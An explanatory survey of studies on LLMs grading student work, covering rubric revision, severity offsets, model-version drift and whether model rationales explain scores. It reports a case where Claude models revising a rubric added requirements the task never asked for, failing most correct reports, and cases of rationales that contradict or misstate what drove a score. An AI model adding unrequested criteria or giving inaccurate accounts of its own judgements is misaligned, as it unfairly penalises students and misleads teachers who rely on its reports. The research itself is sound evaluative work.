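The programming exams gave similar results. On the machine learning exam, Flash-Lite's error rose from 7.5 to 12.5 marks when Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution, but fell slightly when they removed the list of marks for each task. But on the vision exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked more accurately without the solution, apparently because it had been penalising students for harmless differences such as other variable names. Yeadon and colleagues found similar rigidity in physics marking.

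No person marked the Taiwanese answers, so the agreement between models could include shared mistakes. Lin did submit the official answers as if a student had written them, and they earned 99% of the marks, while blank answers earned nothing. This at least rules out the crudest errors. We also learn little about essays from the result, because three of the 12 questions had no official answer and the models gave all the essays on a given question nearly the same mark under every version of the rubric.

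### Letting a model improve the rubric

Some grading tools suggest criteria, and a teacher can ask a chatbot to find gaps in a rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model revises a rubric and no one checks the result. They used reports on security problems in 12 invented cloud-computing systems rather than student work. The researchers had planted flaws in some of the reports, so they knew which ones were correct. A model answered a list of yes-or-no checks about each report, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

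A person wrote about six checks for each system, and 97% of the correct reports passed them. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the checks for ambiguities and gaps and revise them, four times in a row. After that, only 6% of the correct reports passed. A second run ended at 11%, and a run in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised the checks ended at 64%. The models had added requirements that the task did not include, most often that a report should recommend how to fix the problem. Using a different Claude model to apply the checks changed the pass rate by only a few points.

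Such additions are especially harmful under the pass rule, because a report must pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly and independently fail 5% of correct reports, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct reports will pass. Most school rubrics add up points, so a student would usually lose a mark or two to an invented requirement. Even so, the engineering teacher in Washington complained when the platform took off points for things not in the rubric.

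The revisions also removed useful checks. Asgari and colleagues measured each check's contribution using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Here, the checks that fail a report share the credit equally if the report is flawed and the blame equally if it is correct. Of the 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two carried any blame.

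Allowing the model only to delete or merge checks avoided the problem on these reports, but did some harm in a similar test on summaries of conversations. Giving the model marked examples was more useful. Another list, which Claude had written itself, passed only 6% of the correct reports. After the researchers showed Claude 36 reports with the right verdicts and asked it to revise the list once, the list passed more than 80%. A teacher who wants help with a rubric would therefore do well to include some marked answers and to read every new requirement before using it.

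### Changing a criterion or changing the tone

A request for more generous marking can also state what should earn credit. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions under two policies. The baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation, but not for reasoning the student had not written down.

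The liberal policy reduced every model's error. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error in the total score fell from 12.7 to 8.0 marks, on an exam where the human totals spanned about 30 marks. But the correlation between its totals and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so its marks were closer to the human marks overall but may have been worse at separating strong students from weak ones. With only 28 students, the drop in correlation could be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after seeing that the baseline was too harsh on this exam, so it was likely to reduce the error here and might increase it on an exam that the models mark too generously.

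When a teacher changes a criterion, we can predict which scores should move, but the edit can make some scores wrong as well as correct others. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of raising the requirements for a score of 4. This could correctly lower some answers to 3, but it could also lower answers that deserve a 4. They therefore count corrections and new errors separately. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 scores right, and an edit corrects 6 of the wrong ones and makes 2 of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 84%. It would also rise to 84% if the edit corrected 14 scores and made 10 wrong, but five times as many students would lose a correct score.

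Pu and colleagues built a system that proposes edits to the rubric and accepts one only if there is good evidence that it corrects most of the targeted errors and makes few other scores worse. On a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, the system raised GPT-5-mini's exact agreement with human scores from 18% to 47%. The wording of the criteria matters for essays, even if it adds little for questions with an official answer.

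Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* that a model agreed well with experts when the rubric for short science answers had only two grades, but less well as the number of grades increased.

Editing a rubric may also leave a model's scores unchanged. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion for judging each chatbot response in 1,000 health conversations. Every verdict should have reversed too, but only 17% did for one chatbot's responses and 32% for another's. These were not student answers, and some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small, older model wrote them. Conversely, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, found that rewording or reordering a rubric could change the scores even when its meaning stayed the same.

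A teacher who finds the marking too generous could therefore replace "be stricter" with a rule such as "a claim with no evidence earns at most 2 of the 4 points", then have the model mark the same scripts with the old and new versions. Scores above 2 for unsupported claims should fall, and the others should stay the same. The teacher can't check "be stricter" this way, because any score might fall by any amount. If the rubric comes with a reference answer, that answer should fit the new rule too, since the model may otherwise keep marking by the old one.

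## How can a grader be fitted to a teacher's own standard, and does it stay fitted?

Asking a model to mark more strictly or more generously has unpredictable effects. A teacher can instead leave the prompt unchanged, mark some of the essays by hand, and use the differences between their marks and the model's to correct the model's other marks. This works best when the model is too harsh or too generous by about the same amount on every essay. The teacher may have to repeat the process whenever the provider updates the model.

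### Same ranking, different severity

Suppose one model gives five essays 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and another gives them 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. The second model's marks are all 20 points lower, and subtracting a constant from every mark doesn't change a correlation, so both models' marks correlate equally well with the teacher's. But if the pass mark is 50, every essay passes with the first model and only one passes with the second. The models differ in severity, the overall tendency to mark low or high, which correlation doesn't measure.

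*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study with pre-registered hypotheses and main analyses, measured how severely 12 models mark essays. Most of the models are now a generation or more old. Each marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average Llama 3.3 marked 30 points higher than the humans and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points on the same essays. This is equivalent to more than one step on each of ENEM's five criteria, which are marked in steps of 40 points.

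The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and little is known about the markers. This makes it uncertain how harsh each model is, but it doesn't affect the differences between models. Sunkavalli also used American school essays that two trained people had each marked. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most generous models were 15% to 33% apart. Even after allowing for the wider range expected from eleven models than from two people, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

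### Adding a constant

The simplest correction is an offset. The teacher marks a few essays without seeing the model's marks, subtracts the model's mark from their own for each essay, and adds the average difference to every new mark from the model. Here is an invented example with marks out of 100.

| Essay | Teacher | Model | Gap | Model + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| 2 | 55 | 49 | 6 | 57 |
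| 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 48 | 41 | 7 | 49 |
| 5 | 65 | 56 | 9 | 64 |

The average gap is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, so a new essay that the model marks at 52 gets 60. On these five essays the mean absolute error falls from 8 to 1.2. That figure understates the likely error on new essays because the offset was calculated from these same five, so the teacher should check the offset on a few others.

Sunkavalli did this with the Brazilian essays in an additional analysis that was not pre-registered. The error measure was root mean square error, which is like mean absolute error but gives more weight to large gaps. Averaged over the models, the error was 191 points without correction. An offset reduced it to 167 when estimated from 10 hand-marked essays, 162 when estimated from 30, and 160 when estimated from 100. A straight line fitted to 100 essays reduced it to 154.

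These are still large errors. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of about 180, slightly better than the uncorrected models. The best possible straight-line correction leaves an error of

standard deviation × √(1 − correlation²) ≈ 180 × √(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 154.

An offset could therefore recover at most about 37 of the original 191 points. Estimating it from 10 essays recovered about two thirds of those 37 points, and estimating it from 30 recovered almost 80%. The error beyond those 37 points comes from disagreement about which essays are better, which no offset can remove.

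The effect is clearest at a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human graders had passed them. An offset calculated from 100 essays cut this to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed another 16% that should have failed. About a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these models should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

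### When one constant fails

A different model might be too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones:

| Essay | Teacher | Model | Gap | 2.5 × model − 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 52 | −12 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | −6 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| 5 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 80 |

The average gap is zero, so an offset would change nothing. A fitted line works because it can also stretch the marks. The teacher's marks rise by 10 whenever the model's rise by 4, so the slope is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The line must convert a model mark of 60 to a teacher mark of 60, so the constant is 60 − 2.5 × 60 = −90. A new essay that the model marks at 66 gets 75.

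Real marks never fall exactly on a line, so a spreadsheet would fit the line with the smallest squared errors. Stretching the marks also magnifies the model's mistakes, so with this slope, a mark that is 2 points too high becomes 5 points too high. If the model often ranks essays wrongly, the best-fitting line will be flatter and the corrected marks will stay bunched in the middle.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found this bunching in all 18 open-weight models they tested on 1,000 American school essays. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6, and 2.15 to those humans had scored 1. Kimi K2.6's average score was only 0.01 points below the human average, but its scores were also bunched.

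Part of the pattern is statistical, because some essays with a 6 were lucky to get it and a second human would also tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli allowed for this by sorting essays by one person's marks and comparing the models' marks with another person's. The models were still harsher on better essays in two of four writing tasks, but the third task showed no such pattern and the fourth, a long narrative, showed the opposite. A teacher would therefore need to check the gap between model and human scores separately for weak and strong essays before choosing a constant or linear correction.

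On a six-point scale, a model may also give most essays a 3, and stretching the scores can't separate those essays because they all move together. With 100 hand-scored essays, Rangel and Davalos could not improve a single model's agreement with humans by redrawing the boundaries between scores. They did much better by averaging three models and adding essay length to the formula. This gave a QWK of 0.72 with 25 hand-scored essays and 0.76 with 100, about the same as the agreement between two humans.

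However, essay length alone reached 0.69, and the three models without length reached only 0.62. One of the fitted formulas gives a 4 to a 610-word essay that all three models scored 3, but keeps a 340-word essay with the same scores at 3. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions with serious consequences because it can reward students for writing more.

The strongest closed models may need less correction. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.75 without any correction, but it was tested on only 50 of these essays, so its true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

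### How many essays does the teacher have to mark?

The number of essays needed to reveal a grader's bias, meaning an average gap too large to put down to chance, depends on the criterion. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) looked for the smallest sufficient sample in three sets of essays. Its best model, Llama-3.1-70B, marked grammar and conventions about 1 point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to show it. Detecting a bias on content took 95 to 340 essays, and in one test 6,508 were not enough. Organisation took 15 to 525.

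The main reason is that the bias on content was small, at most 0.18 points. As a rough rule,

essays needed ≈ (2 × spread of the individual gaps ÷ bias)².

If the gaps typically vary by 0.8 points, it takes about three essays to detect a bias of 1 point, but about 250 to detect a bias of 0.1. Cohesion is a higher-order criterion like content, yet 5 to 85 essays were enough to detect its bias. That bias was 0.12 points when the prompt only named the criteria and 0.55 when it included the full rubric, and the larger bias was much easier to detect. A bias that takes hundreds of essays to detect is usually too small to be worth correcting.

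Detecting a bias also takes fewer essays than measuring it accurately. The Brazilian marks were still typically off by about 160 points after an offset, so an offset estimated from 10 essays is uncertain by about 160 ÷ √10 ≈ 51 points. With 30 essays the uncertainty is 29 points, and with 100 it is 16. An error in the offset hardly changes the average error, but it matters at a pass mark because it shifts every student's mark in the same direction.

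Kucia and colleagues recommend trying such corrections before fine-tuning. If the rubric has separate criteria, each should have its own offset, because grammar scores may need an extra point when content scores don't.

A correction for one rubric may be wrong for another. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall mark instead of five separate ones, severity on the same Brazilian essays changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations. New assignments under the same rubric are less of a problem. Rangel and Davalos fitted their formula to six assignments and tested it on a seventh. They repeated this for each assignment, and the average QWK was still 0.74.

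### Refining the rubric with an expert

If a model misunderstands a criterion, it may give some answers too many points and others too few. An offset can't fix that, so the rubric itself needs revising. In *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, Chu, Li and colleagues describe GradeOpt, a system that looks for patterns in a model's grading errors and adds rules to prevent them. One question asked maths teachers what a student understood about the relationship between an object's height and its shadow. GradeOpt added a rule that an answer mentioning equivalent ratios should earn 1 point even without a detailed analysis.

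GradeHITL, by Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, brings an expert into this process:

1. GPT-4o grades answers that experts have already scored, and the system collects its errors.
2. GPT-4o generates questions about the rubric and the answers, such as what a term means or how fully an answer must explain an idea.
3. A human expert answers the questions that come from GPT-4o's least confident scores. A language model answers the rest.
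4. The system tries out each question and its answer on other scored work, and discards the pair if it doesn't lead to correct scores.
5. GPT-4o uses the remaining pairs to write or revise the added rules, leaving the experts' own rubric unchanged. The system keeps the versions that agree best with the experts.

Li and colleagues tested this on six questions about teaching maths, with 1,376 answers from teachers. Averaged over the questions, GPT-4o gave the same score as the experts 62% of the time with a plain prompt, 80% with GradeOpt and 82% with GradeHITL. Most of the improvement therefore came from the automatic rewriting. Each question had only about 46 test answers, so a single answer changes the agreement rate on that question by about 2 percentage points.

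GradeHITL also has a component that learns to select useful pairs. When the researchers replaced it with random selection, average accuracy was no better than GradeOpt's. They did not test a version in which the expert answered every question or none, so the expert's own contribution is unclear.

Rewriting a rubric also takes more marked work than fitting an offset. GradeHITL used about 180 scored answers per question, more than most teachers have for a new assignment. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used 200 scored essays for each essay set. Its automatic rubric revisions improved four of five models on one set, but only two of five on another.

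A rule that corrects one kind of error can cause another. In *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026) found that GradeOpt's accuracy sometimes fell from one round of revisions to the next. Their newer system handles each kind of error separately, such as giving a 1 to an answer that deserves a 0. Without consulting an expert, it raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy to 78%, compared with 70% for GradeOpt.

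A refined rubric can also fit one group of respondents better than another. GradeOpt raised accuracy on the original answers to the shadow question from 85% to 92%. When new teachers answered the same question, accuracy was 67% with the original rubric and 70% with the refined one. The new answers were therefore harder to grade in general, but the refinement also helped less. Refitting the rules to 100 of the new answers raised accuracy to 78%.

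### What happens when the model changes

Providers regularly replace their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average mark changed for every pair.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
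| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. Sonnet 4.5 marked 56 points too low, so a school might have added 56 to every mark. If it kept adding 56 after moving to Sonnet 4.6, its marks would be 133 points too low on average, and this year's students would seem much weaker than last year's. A new offset calculated from 100 essays would correct the shift to within about 13 points.

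Sunkavalli used the models through Amazon's cloud platform, so changes in how the platform runs them may have contributed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out hidden updates by using fixed versions of open-weight models, but their models scored machine-learning research proposals instead of student work. One update made a Qwen model more generous. After another, a Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which no constant offset or linear adjustment can correct.

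A grader's accuracy can also stay the same while its individual results change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 12 maths tasks before and after an update. Its accuracy stayed the same because three correct answers became wrong and three wrong ones became right.

If a new model version grades differently, changing the prompt may not restore the old standard. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed research papers and were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

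Graders cannot always keep using the old version of a model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after the provider classed it as a legacy model, so it never marked the English essays. Seven of the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested disappeared from the hosting service before the researchers had finished. A school that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using the same version.

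To detect a shift, a school can keep a fixed set of essays with the old model's marks and have the new model mark them too. This requires no new human marking unless the marks have moved. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays, because the change in an individual essay's mark varied by at least 47 points. An average over 20 essays is therefore uncertain by at least 47 ÷ √20 ≈ 11 points, which is too much to detect a 19-point shift reliably.

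For this test, Sunkavalli had each model mark every essay three times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a model that marks too harshly or too leniently. If an essay deserves 600 and a harsh model gives it 400, 420 and 410, the average is 190 points too low, and more runs wouldn't correct that. Combining different models doesn't remove the errors they share either. Rangel and Davalos found that the median of their best three models agreed with humans no better than the best model alone.

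## Do the model's written reasons explain its score?

Teachers often decide whether to trust a score by reading the model's reasons for it, but a rationale can seem sensible without explaining the score. A rationale is plausible if it reads like a good reason, given the rubric and the student's work, whether or not it matches the reasons human markers give. It is faithful only if the things it mentions produced the score.

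Suppose a student writes an essay arguing that school should start later, and a model gives it 11 out of 20. The model's rationale is that the student claims teenagers would sleep longer but offers no evidence. The essay does lack evidence for this claim, and the rubric asks for it, so the rationale is plausible. The teacher also gives the essay 11, but because it ignores the arguments for starting early, so the two reasons don't match. And if the model actually took the marks off for spelling, its rationale isn't faithful either.

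A rationale can also be faithful without being plausible. If the rubric doesn't mention spelling, "there are many spelling mistakes" is a poor reason for a low score. But if the model did lower the score for spelling, the rationale is useful because it shows the teacher that the model is marking something it shouldn't.

It also matters whether the model writes the rationale before or after the score. A model produces its text in order, so a rationale written after the score can't have influenced it. A rationale written before the score could have, but the model might have given the same score without it.

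### Two tests of faithfulness

In both tests, someone changes the student's work and the model marks it again. A deletion test removes the passages that the rationale cites. If the score hardly changes, those passages probably contributed little to it. When the rationale cites something missing, like the fault in the essay, there is no passage to delete. A repair test handles this case by fixing the fault and checking whether the score rises.

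Here are some invented results for the essay. The model marks each version five times, because its score may vary a little even when nothing has changed.

| Version of the essay | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.2 |
| 30 words of evidence added | 11.8 |
| 30 words added that repeat the introduction | 11.8 |
| Spelling corrected | 14.4 |

Adding evidence raises the score by 0.6 points, but so does padding of the same length, so the gain probably comes from the extra words or from chance. Correcting the spelling adds 3.2 points. The missing evidence is a fault in the essay, but it barely lowered the score, and a student who followed the model's advice would be disappointed with the new score. The teacher would need to try this on several essays before drawing conclusions about the grader in general.

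Sometimes repairing the fault that a rationale names does not raise the score, even though the rationale is right. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing because its assets are too high and it already owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough to rule the family out. A model that mentions only the assets gives a true reason, but the family will be refused again after reducing them. Arunkumar had 20 models explain refusals under rules for benefits and computer access. When several reasons applied, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason did not mention enough for the person to get a different result.

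The same thing can happen in grading if a rubric allows at most 2 points out of 4 for an essay that lacks evidence or ignores the other side. An essay with both faults cannot score above 2 until the student fixes both. So before concluding that a rationale is unfaithful, the teacher should also try repairing all the faults together, including any the rationale left out.

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, made edits of this kind to 1,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Correcting the language errors raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores by an average of 0.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. Shuffling each essay's sentences lowered the scores by only 0.29. GPT-4 Turbo had made the corrections itself, so it may partly have favoured its own wording.

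The researchers then checked whether the model's feedback reflected the edits, using essays by school students who were learning English. Three people compared the feedback on the original and edited versions without seeing the essays. From the feedback, they could tell that errors had been corrected in 72% of pairs, but that sentences had been shuffled in only 20%. One likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo suggested improvements to the organisation of most essays, shuffled or not. A comment that fits almost any essay doesn't explain to a teacher why this one got its score. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the same tests work on any grader.

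### Do models and human markers give the same reasons?

The plausibility of a model's explanation is the easiest thing to check, since a person only has to read it alongside the answer and the rubric. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025), human annotators checked explanations this way for two sets of student answers. When the model's score matched the human one, 96% of its explanations fitted the rubric in one set and 76% in the other. Some explanations also made sense when the scores differed, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the score is right.

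Comparing models' reasons with human ones is harder. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) used emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese for a practice exam task. Seven models saw examples, some of them marked by a certified exam rater, then scored the emails from 0 to 6 and explained their scores. The researchers compared these explanations with the rater's.

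They used a program called SBERT to turn each rationale into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average similarity, with the number of emails in brackets.

| Model | QWK with the rater | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores were one point apart |
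|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) |

In Hua and colleagues' figures, the rationales of six of the seven models were less similar to the rater's when the scores matched, although the differences are mostly small and could be due to chance. Hua and colleagues conclude the opposite, that matching scores went with more similar rationales. The models whose scores agreed best with the rater's also weren't the ones with the most similar rationales. GPT-4o's scores agreed best, but its rationales were much less similar to the rater's than those of o1, whose scores agreed considerably less well.

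The similarity measure is also crude. Before the comparison, the researchers removed common words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", so "The student did not answer the question" and "the student answered the question" would have looked almost identical. They also removed Chinese characters, which deleted anything the rationales quoted from the emails. A high similarity may mean only that two rationales discuss the same topics.

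*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) looked more directly at the content of the comments, using 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Three models' scores correlated at about 0.8 with the instructors' scores, but their comments differed considerably. On answers that an instructor had given 0 to 2 out of 10, 31% of the instructors' comments pointed out a misunderstanding, compared with 5% to 7% of the models' comments. The models mostly listed what was missing and suggested improvements. They also praised something in about half of these answers, while the instructors did so in 23%. This may be the kind of mismatch that confused the English teacher's students in Washington, who got positive comments with low scores.

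Zhao and colleagues found the misunderstandings by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they will have missed some that were described differently. The instructors' comments were also about twice as long, which left more room to mention misunderstandings. A model may also have taken marks off for a misunderstanding without mentioning it. The difference in comments matters to a student who wants to know what they got wrong, but it doesn't show what produced the scores.

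### Does the evidence a model picks affect its score?

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used deletion tests to compare two ways of finding the sentences behind a score. The scores rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7, using transcripts of maths lessons, not student work. One method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value and estimates how much each part of an input, here each sentence, raised or lowered a model's score. It compares the score with and without a sentence, across many combinations of the other sentences.

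The researchers applied SHAP to small language models they had fine-tuned to score the transcripts. They also asked nine open-weight LLMs to list the ten sentences that mattered most. On average, an LLM's list shared only one or two sentences with SHAP's top ten. They then deleted the chosen sentences one by one and had the models score what was left.

For BERT large, the small model that reacted most, deleting a sentence chosen by SHAP lowered the score by an average of 0.033 points, compared with 0.008 for a random sentence. Results for the LLMs varied widely. Deleting the sentences Qwen3 235B had chosen lowered its score by 0.039 points per sentence, more than for any other model in the study, while random deletions made almost no difference. For Mistral Small, the drops were 0.003 for its own choices and 0.002 for random ones, so its list explained very little about its score.

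Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the LLMs' own choices, partly because deleting the LLMs' chosen sentences hardly affected the small models, while deleting the top SHAP sentence often changed an LLM's score noticeably. But the small overlap between the lists may only mean that different models rely on different sentences. The small models also scored no more accurately than always guessing the middle score, with average errors of 0.96 to 1.00 points compared with 0.96 for guessing. SHAP may have described these models accurately, but they barely distinguished good feedback from bad.

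All the effects were small too. Even for Qwen3 235B, the effects of ten deletions added up to only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. One reason may be that some deletions raise the score and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel out in the average. The results support testing each model's choice of evidence, but they don't show that SHAP would give teachers better explanations of essay scores.

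### Rationales that contradict the score

Sometimes a teacher can tell, without changing the student's work, that a rationale doesn't explain the score. Habibullah and colleagues found many such cases among the programming exams that models had marked under the strict instruction, which banned partial credit. They read the rationales from two runs for students who had received zero on the first question, worth 12 marks.

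With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 86 of 437 such rationales (20%) listed marks for parts of the answer, as did 152 of 357 (43%) with Qwen3-Coder-30B. On average, the marks in each of these rationales added up to between 2 and 3. The highest total was 10, for the answer mentioned earlier that both human graders had given full marks.

These figures show that a model can produce a reasonable assessment and a score that doesn't reflect it. They come from two related models with an unusually harmful prompt, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. If a rationale lists points, software can add them up and flag any script where the total differs from the score. A matching total wouldn't show that the model used those points to reach the score, since it could have chosen the score first and then listed points that add up to it.

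Irrelevant information can also influence a rationale. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries, some with misleading labels about who or what had written them. The texts stayed the same, but the models' choices and explanations shifted towards the labels. The shift was much smaller when the models had to write down their evidence, with quotations, and then score from those notes without changing them. A school could test for this by attaching different previous grades to the same essay and comparing the rationales. Some graders score each criterion separately, which makes it easier to see what a score is based on.

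### Are human markers any less opaque?

A teacher can't observe everything that went into their own judgement either. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, which reports randomised trials with 271 students in 2023/24. Instructors marked about ten randomly chosen answers to each question and gave them to GPT-4 as examples. GPT-4 then marked the remaining 88% of the 3,080 answers. Heinrich and colleagues point out that human markers get tired, often apply unwritten criteria, and may let their impression of a student affect the grade. A prompt is visible, and a teacher can run it again on the same answer without revealing who wrote it.

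Human comments can be a poor guide to the score. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) describes an assessor who wrote "Decent number of citations" on three essays and gave them 6, 7 and 8 for that criterion. Another assessor accidentally marked the same essay twice, on different days, and changed four of the nine scores by a point. It would therefore be unfair to require a model's rationale to determine its exact score, since human comments don't.

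Students in the political science trials asked for a regrade of about 1.4% of answers, and slightly more often when a human had done the marking. This low rate is reassuring about obvious errors, but it is little evidence that the written reasons reflect how the model scored the answers, because students have less reason to complain when the explanation is plausible.

Rerunning a prompt doesn't always reproduce the score. Habibullah and colleagues ran Flash-Lite five times on the vision exam with its randomness setting at zero and got identical scores, but this consistency did not extend to the machine learning exam. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that a rerun may become impossible once a company retires a model. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether GPT-4 avoids the bias and fatigue of human markers.

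A model may give the same score every time for the wrong reason, such as taking marks off for spelling when it shouldn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested models that evaluate text in general, not student work. Highly stable models scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that changed the quality being judged. A hidden fault like this is also more serious in a model that marks every script than in one examiner who marks a small share of them.

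The strongest part of the argument is that a model can mark an edited essay with no memory of the original. A human marker who has already read the essay can't do that, so deletion and repair tests are much easier to run on a model. Knowing that human markers are opaque doesn't help the student who got 11 out of 20 for the essay on school hours, but their teacher can correct the spelling and run the prompt again to find out whether the spelling lowered the score.

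## Can each criterion be scored and checked separately?

Many LLM graders give a separate score for each criterion, such as grammar, organisation and use of evidence. A teacher who disagrees with the grammar score can then correct it and leave the others alone. Separate scores make the grading easier to check only if the grammar score depends on the grammar. If every score reflects the same overall impression, the teacher learns little more from five scores than from one.

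### Halo in human and model scores

Halo is the tendency of an overall impression to pull the scores on separate criteria together. Suppose an essay deserves 5 for evidence and 2 for grammar. A marker who admires the argument might give it 5 and 4. Researchers documented this in human markers long before language models existed.

Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on most criteria, so scores on different criteria would rise and fall together even without it. Sunkavalli's audit therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. It measured halo as the correlation between different criteria in how far the actual scores were above or below the predicted ones. Halo is 0 if a grader who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted is no more likely to score its evidence higher than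 predicted.

When 11 models marked the same American essays as trained people, on the same criteria, the median model showed less halo than the people did. On one set of essays, the median model had a halo of 0.19, while the two people had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median model had 0.37 and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli's planned comparison had pointed the other way, with an average halo of 0.26 for 12 models and 0.15 for people. But in that comparison the models marked Brazilian essays and the people marked the two American sets, and the criteria also differed.

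The people's halo figures were much higher in the second comparison, although their scores had not changed. One likely reason is that the second calculation estimated each essay's quality mostly from the models' scores. If a person liked an essay more than the models did, all of that person's scores would be higher than predicted, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli therefore considers it unsettled whether models show more halo than trained people.

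A simple way to reduce a model's halo is to have it score each criterion in a separate request. Sunkavalli did this with six of the cheaper models, which marked 125 Brazilian essays on five criteria. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six models. This method takes five requests per essay instead of one. The lower halo also doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because random errors that differ between criteria would lower the correlation between their scores too.

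Splitting the rubric can make a grader less accurate. RAND, an American research organisation, compared several ways of building LLM graders and found that marking by separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The best method gave the model a single rubric. Kucia and colleagues found that models agreed more closely with people on one overall score than on separate criteria. For separate criteria, a few keywords in the prompt generally worked better than a long description.

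### Looking for the criteria inside the model

Even when a request names only one criterion, the model processes the whole essay, so spelling mistakes might lower the essay's score for evidence. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside 25 open-weight models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read and change these numbers in an open-weight model. All 25 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

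The models scored 21 short answers, 24 emails and 30 essays from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Each of the 75 responses had one overall human score.

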